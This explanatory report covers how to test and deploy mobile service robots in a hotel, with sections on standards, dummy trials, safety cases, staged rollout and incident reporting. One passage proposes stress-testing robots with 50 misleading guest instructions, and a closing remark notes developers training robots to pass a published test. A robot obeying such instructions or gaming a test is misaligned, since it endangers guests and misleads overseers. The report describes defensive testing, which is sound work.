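ISO (2020) collects test methods for the service robots that ISO 13482 covers. The tests cover how a robot stops before an obstacle or a step down, brakes on slopes, drives on slippery ground, identifies objects and responds to losing contact with a remote control. The maker uses its own risk assessment to choose the tests and their settings. ISO advises using the methods with care because, at publication, nobody had evaluated them broadly and too few facilities existed to compare results between laboratories.

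Some of the default test conditions are lenient. Unless the maker specifies otherwise, the test floor has a friction coefficient of 0.75 to 1.0, and the robot starts fully charged. Even when dry, the hotel's tiles are more slippery than the default floor, with a coefficient of 0.6. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s could stop in 7 cm on the default floor, but it needs 34 cm on the wet lobby tiles. ISO does call for worst-case conditions where they apply, so a buyer should ask which floor the maker used.

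ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) specifies how to measure the force and pressure when a robot touches a person. It doesn't cover falls, which can do more harm than the impact. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a 60 kg robot, the same weight as the hotel's, into a dummy of a small child (1.0 m, 15 kg). They also tested the robot carrying a passenger dummy, 133 kg in all. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, they found no significant risk of serious head or chest injury from the impact. But in 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy's fall onto concrete would probably have caused a serious head injury, and a low speed did not remove that risk. A dummy can't put out its hands or regain its balance, so these trials can't show how often a real child would fall.

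ASTM (2025) lists ten standards for mobile robots, including methods for testing docking and for imitating poor communications. A hotel could run ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021), which suits robot users as well as makers. In 2021, ASTM began drafting a test of how vehicles react to stationary objects because no standard test existed (ASTM, 2021). Robotics 24/7's *ASTM Committee F45 on Robotics Completes Spring Meetings* describes another draft, on moving obstacles. Neither draft was among the ten standards listed in 2025.

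| What the tester wants to know | Published method | What the hotel has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot brake for a leg in its path? | ASTM obstacle test | Children, crawling people, wheelchairs |
| Does it stop and stay upright on slopes and slippery floors? | ISO methods for service robots | The hotel's own floors, a nearly empty battery |
| How hard does it press on a person? | ISO contact measurement | Whether the person falls |
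| What does it do when messages stop? | ASTM and ISO methods | The lift, and messages that arrive late |
| What does it do when something blinds its sensors? | No dedicated test in these collections | The whole test |
| Can a guest's words make it unsafe? | No dedicated test in these collections | The whole test |

### Running trials in the building

The tester gives each trial two marks, one for the task and one for the safety rules. The tester also runs a simulated copy of every real trial, with the same floor, positions and timing, to check whether the same violations occur in simulation.

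Good results in a tidy corridor at noon are weak evidence that a robot will do well in the same corridor at night with room-service trays on the floor. The tester can list the lighting, floors and clutter that occur in the hotel and pick a random combination for each trial. A tester who chooses the combinations by hand can too easily favour conditions in which the robot does well.

Tests should use dummies before people, as ISO recommends. The hotel needs dummies representing at least a standing child, a crawling child, an adult lying down and an adult in a wheelchair. But dummies don't hesitate or change direction, so the next trials need adult volunteers of different heights, including wheelchair users, people who walk with a stick and someone kneeling as a cleaner would. The tester explains the risks to them, and the robot starts at 0.3 m/s while an operator holds a stop button. People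 who expect a robot tend to watch for it, so it helps to give the volunteers something to read and not tell them when it will arrive.

Sensor tests should recreate the conditions that cause failures, since one condition can affect several sensors at once. Serve reported such a case in Chicago, where three sensors failed together in front of clean glass. A tester who unplugs one sensor at a time would miss this kind of failure. In a hotel, the tester could fog the lenses with steam, drive the robot into low sun or throw a coat over it. Other trials block the wireless signal in the lift, or delay messages by half a second and by two seconds. The robot passes if it reaches a safe place and stays there. A lift doorway does not count as safe.

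Testers can cut a robot's power halfway up a ramp to check whether its brakes hold, and during a handover to check whether its arm drops the item. A two-legged robot needs to be fenced off for this test because it can fall when it loses power.

A robot that follows spoken or written instructions will also receive bad ones. ISO's collection includes a test with several or unintended command devices, but a misleading instruction from a guest is harder to screen out than a signal from a second remote control. The tester could write 50 misleading instructions, such as a child asking the robot to chase them, a guest insisting that it hurry past a wheelchair, or a note on a tray directing it to the swimming pool. The robot must keep to its speed limit, stopping distance and permitted areas in every case. If an instruction only makes it deliver towels to the wrong room, that counts as a task failure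 rather than a safety failure.

### A full test: a child steps from a doorway

Suppose a child steps out a distance w ahead of the robot, which drives at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes with deceleration a. The remaining gap is

gap = w − ( v × t + v² / (2a) )

At 1.0 m/s, the hotel robot can't stop in time for a child who appears 50 cm ahead. At 0.5 m/s, reacting in 0.2 s and braking at 1.5 m/s², it stops 32 cm away, which just satisfies the 30 cm rule. On the ramp, where it brakes at only 1.0 m/s², it has to slow to 0.45 m/s. The developer therefore limits the robot to these speeds near doors, and the test checks whether it stops at least 30 cm away.

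To set up the test, the tester closes a corridor and mounts a child dummy on a low sled behind an open door. When the robot breaks a light beam, a motor pulls the dummy into its path. A ceiling camera films the robot and the dummy at 120 frames per second. ASTM's 30 frames per second would be enough to measure the gap between them, but at that rate a reaction time of 0.2 s would last only six frames.

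The test uses 30 doorways. The dummy wears light or dark clothing and walks, runs or crawls. Lighting, floor, battery charge and load vary at random.

| Trials | What happens | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | The dummy enters 0.5 to 2 m ahead | The robot stays at least 30 cm away and drops nothing |
| 60 | The same, but a constant "drive forward" command replaces the policy | The same |
| 60 | The dummy enters 10 cm ahead, too late to avoid contact | The robot brakes within 0.2 s, stays below the force limit and does not push or roll over the dummy |

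The 60 trials without the policy show whether the protective stop works by itself. In every trial, the robot must also stay still for five seconds while the dummy remains in its path.

In a test with a dummy, a camera records the robot's reaction time, the smallest gap between them and the speed at any contact. Sensors in the dummy measure chest force and head acceleration. The robot's log shows whether the policy or the protective stop braked first. If the protective stop does nearly all the braking, the policy is weaker than the test result suggests.

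**Number of trials.** If the 300 trials produce no violations, they support an upper limit on the violation rate of between 1% and about 10%. The lower figure applies if the outcomes are independent, and the higher one if they depend entirely on the doorway. At three minutes each, the 420 trials take two people three days.

One violation fails the robot. The developer then finds the cause, corrects it and starts again from zero with newly drawn conditions.

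If this version of the policy passes the test, it may drive past doors in these corridors at the tested speeds, under supervision. The result doesn't cover the lobby, higher speeds or children who appear closer than 50 cm. If each of the fleet's 219,000 deliveries a year involves one encounter, and a child steps out in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a child will step out 219 times a year. At a 1% violation rate, about two of those encounters would be close passes.

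Braking also can't protect a child who runs into the robot, because a child running at 3 m/s hits it almost as hard when it is standing still as when it is moving slowly. In the crash tests, a chest impact with the 60 kg robot at 3.1 m/s carried a 32% risk of serious injury. Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations suggest that a rubber covering could cut the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82%. The hotel should therefore pad the robot's sides as well as its front and test the padding with the same dummy.

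### Changes for a warehouse aisle and a pavement crossing

In a warehouse, the tester moves an adult dummy out from behind a rack, and places another in a kneeling position beside a stopped vehicle while a second vehicle approaches. A mechanic's leg was broken in 2021 in the second situation. The robot carries its heaviest load at full speed over dust and scraps of plastic wrap, and the tester records whether the load slides. The robot's pass can depend on lane markings and staff training only if some trials include a worker who ignores them.

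When a pavement robot crosses a road, it moves into the path of traffic. At 1.5 m/s, it takes 5.3 seconds to cross an 8 m road, and a bus at 50 km/h travels 74 m in that time. The robot therefore has to detect the bus from at least 74 m away or rely on reading a signal correctly. The test needs a closed road and a soft, remotely driven target in place of the bus. The signals should include a red light with a lit billboard behind it, as in Tallinn.

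The pass rule also changes to require that the robot never enter on red or make the vehicle brake. If it loses its connection halfway across, it must finish crossing or return to the kerb rather than stop. A child dummy should also appear from between parked cars beside the kerb.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* explains why test results are enough to support a claim of safety. The claim states what is safe and where, the evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument connects the two. Engineers often draw a safety case in *goal structuring notation*, a diagram that splits a large claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument holds only while its stated assumptions are true.

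UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), is the best-known standard for safety cases for autonomous machines. It uses self-driving cars as its main example, though many of its prompts suit other ground vehicles. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples of questions a maker must answer, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. But the standard sets no pass or fail criteria, so a maker could answer every question and still choose a lax limit on close passes.

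The University of York's methods are more specific about how to build the safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole machine. AMLAS (Paterson and colleagues) covers a learned component inside it, in six stages from setting the scope to deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies trained by reinforcement learning. For these policies, the simulator replaces the training data, so the safety case must also justify the simulator. Makers of robots with vision-language-action models could also borrow from *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers reusable arguments for cars.

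SACE divides the main claim into two parts, that the machine is safe inside its operating domain and that it stays safe if it leaves. For the hotel robot, the second part means detecting that it has rolled onto an unmapped terrace and stopping there without blocking the door. SACE covers one machine up to deployment, so the hotel has to add its own claims about updates and about faults that affect all 20 robots.

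One claim in the hotel's safety case could be that the robot stays at least 30 cm from a child who steps out of a doorway at least 50 cm ahead. If the robot is moving slowly enough, detects the child and stops within 20 cm, at least 30 cm remain.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps to the speed limit near doors | Safety controller settings, speed logs | A door missing from the map |
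| The scanner detects the child | 60 trials without the policy | A dirty scanner, a child below the beam |
| The robot stops within 20 cm | Stopping tests on every floor | New floor polish, worn brakes |
| The policy does not drive on too early | 300 trials with the policy | An update |
| The tested doorways resemble the others | A survey of every door | Renovation |

Such a branch can easily have a gap. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* reports an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which a vehicle avoids the pedestrians it has detected by manoeuvring around them, or by stopping if it can't get around them. Both actions depend on detection, so a complete case also needs a branch for people the vehicle fails to detect.

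### Safety cases and confirmation bias

People who argue that their robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this *confirmation bias* and poor handling of uncertainty among the criticisms of safety cases.

One reply is to let somebody else design the tests. In Imrie and colleagues' method, a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see while they build the system. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions:

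| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle. The longer time in unsafe zones supports this well, but the success rate doesn't, because its standard error is about 3 percentage points with 250 trials. The developers' own test was also weak because it compared an average with a limit meant for every mission, and an average of 15.9 steps can include many missions above 20.

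Another reply is to argue separately that the evidence deserves confidence. SACE marks the points where the safety case must justify something it relies on, such as the completeness of the hazard list. This helps more with uncertainty than with bias, because the same optimistic team may write the justification.

Outside review is a stronger safeguard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) presents the safety case as a basis for audits. The format suits them because an auditor can challenge each link in the argument separately, whereas a folder of test reports doesn't show those links. The hotel could pay an outsider to fill in the last column of its table before the team sees the results.

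On balance, a safety case makes bias easier to find but doesn't prevent it. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle exists only in simulation, so their example can't show that robots with safety cases injure fewer people. They plan a demonstration on a physical robot.

### From a closed corridor to normal service

Passing the site tests shouldn't put all 20 robots among guests the next morning. The hotel can open to people in stages, with rules that it writes down beforehand:

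| Stage | Who is near the robots | Entry rule | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed corridor | Dummies, then volunteers | The hazard analysis is complete and the protective stop works | Any safety violation |
| Staff areas, 2 robots | Trained staff | The robot has passed every site test | Any unplanned contact or failed protective stop |
| One guest floor, 3 robots | Guests, with an attendant beside each robot | 500 hours among staff without a stop | The same, or seven close passes in a week |
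| Normal service, growing to 20 robots | Everyone | Eight weeks among guests without a stop | The same, with the weekly limit recalculated, or remote help that arrives too late |

The figure of seven assumes three robots that each make three deliveries an hour for ten hours a day and so meet about 630 guests a week. If the hotel accepts close passes in 0.5% of encounters, it should expect about three a week. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 24.

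Eight weeks on the guest floor yield 1,680 robot-hours. Even if nobody is injured in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 180 injuries per 100,000 robot-hours, so this stage can't show that injuries are rare. It is useful for measuring close passes and finding situations nobody thought of while few robots are running and someone is there to intervene.

When a stop rule applies, the hotel should halt every robot running the same policy version, because they share its faults. After the repair, the robots go back at least one stage.

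Companies already use staged plans. Robotics & Automation News reports that GXO and Apptronik will assess each of the Apollo robot's jobs separately in their trials. Separate assessment makes sense because evidence from moving totes may not apply to packing. Uber (2025) has planning, demonstration and operational phases for robots and vehicles, with an on-site demonstration before they join its platform.

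### Remote help and records of interventions

In normal service, a remote operator who sees through the robot's cameras replaces the attendant. The operator is too slow to prevent most collisions. If the video is delayed by half a second and the operator takes one second to react, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 75 cm before the operator's command takes effect. Remote operators also make mistakes. Coco said one of its operators did so when its robot went through a bus shelter. The operator should therefore choose between manoeuvres that the robot proposes, and should not be able to override the protective stop.

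Suppose a hotel has 20 robots, and each needs a person's help for three minutes once every five hours. Helping them takes one person 12 minutes an hour. But if a fire alarm makes all 20 need help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes, so the robots have to be able to clear an escape route without help. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for robots in nuclear facilities, where the safety case must specify how the system handles failures without human intervention.

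The hotel should log every intervention, whether a remote operator, an attendant or a guest made it. Each entry should include the time, place, policy version, reason and sensor data from the preceding seconds. If an attendant pulls a child away from the robot, the hotel should count this as a contact unless the log shows that the robot was already stopping. Otherwise, careful attendants would make a dangerous robot look safe. A falling intervention rate can also be misleading, because attendants may have stopped paying attention.

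Operators mostly publish how many totes, deliveries, miles or hours their robots completed, but not how many times people intervened during that work, so outsiders can't tell how often a person did the difficult part. Field failures usually become public only when someone films them or sues. There is just as little evidence about trial conditions. If GXO and Apptronik published the safety limits for their trials together with the results, others could judge whether the robots met those limits.

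### Retesting after updates

An update can invalidate an earlier test result. Repeating the child test after every monthly retraining would take 252 hours a year, compared with 84 hours for quarterly updates. A hotel therefore has good reason to accept fewer updates, except those that fix a safety problem.

The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. After the map is updated, staff can check the speed limit at every door. After retraining, the developer repeats the simulated trials, the child test and any other test that the change could affect. The new version then runs on two supervised robots for a week before the others receive it. A change to the safety controller or the brakes calls for repeating all the site tests. The old version should stay available so that the hotel can go back to it the same day.

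Changes to the building, such as floor polish or a new carpet, can make a claim in the safety case false even if the robot has not been updated. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement that warns of this, such as the stopping distance in a daily brake check. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the 2023 edition defines one form of these indicators more precisely and adds requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

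### Reporting incidents

Self-driving cars face stricter reporting duties than robots. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and it has published the data. California has required companies testing such cars to report how often the system gave up control or a safety driver took over. These counts are hard to compare because companies drive in different places and may differ on which events to include, but they gave the public data to scrutinise.

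NHTSA's reporting order covers motor vehicles, so it doesn't apply to hotel robots or, normally, to small delivery robots on the pavement. Washington State's 48-hour reporting rule for delivery robots is closer to the rules for cars. In a hotel, an employer must tell OSHA when a worker is hospitalised, but this duty doesn't cover a guest with the same injury. None of these reporting duties for robots covers near misses.

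Contracts fill part of the gap. Uber expects its partners to report collisions, safety incidents, traffic citations and complaints every month. Those reports go to Uber, so they do little to help a city or a competing operator using the same type of robot. A useful public report would also include the hours worked, the number of encounters and the policy version.

### Small operators and independent testers

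The documents are cheap. ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for its collection of service-robot tests, and the contact-measurement document costs 181. Labour costs far more, since ten tests as large as the child test would take 60 person-days. The hotel group can spread that over 20 robots, at three person-days each, but a guesthouse with one robot would need all 60.

It makes more sense for the maker to run the large tests once for each policy version, on a wide range of floors and with dummies of different sizes. The guesthouse could then spend a day testing the robot in its own most difficult places, such as the mirror by the lift, the ramp and the darkest doorway. A day of trials can't prove that violations are rare, but it may reveal a problem that the maker's building doesn't have.

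This arrangement depends on trusting the maker's results, which is the best argument for independent testers. Uber assesses whether a partner's safety submission is credible but doesn't verify the evidence behind it. If the city doesn't check either, a delivery robot can reach customers without anyone outside the maker's company having confirmed its test results. UL Solutions already sells outside testing and certification for delivery robots.

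The maker usually pays for independent testing, so a tester who fails too many robots may lose customers. Developers may also train their robots to pass a published test. Both problems would shrink if several makers or insurers paid into a common fund and the tester chose the doorways, dummies and lighting at random after receiving the robot. Small operators would gain the most, because they could compare robots using results they could not afford to produce themselves.
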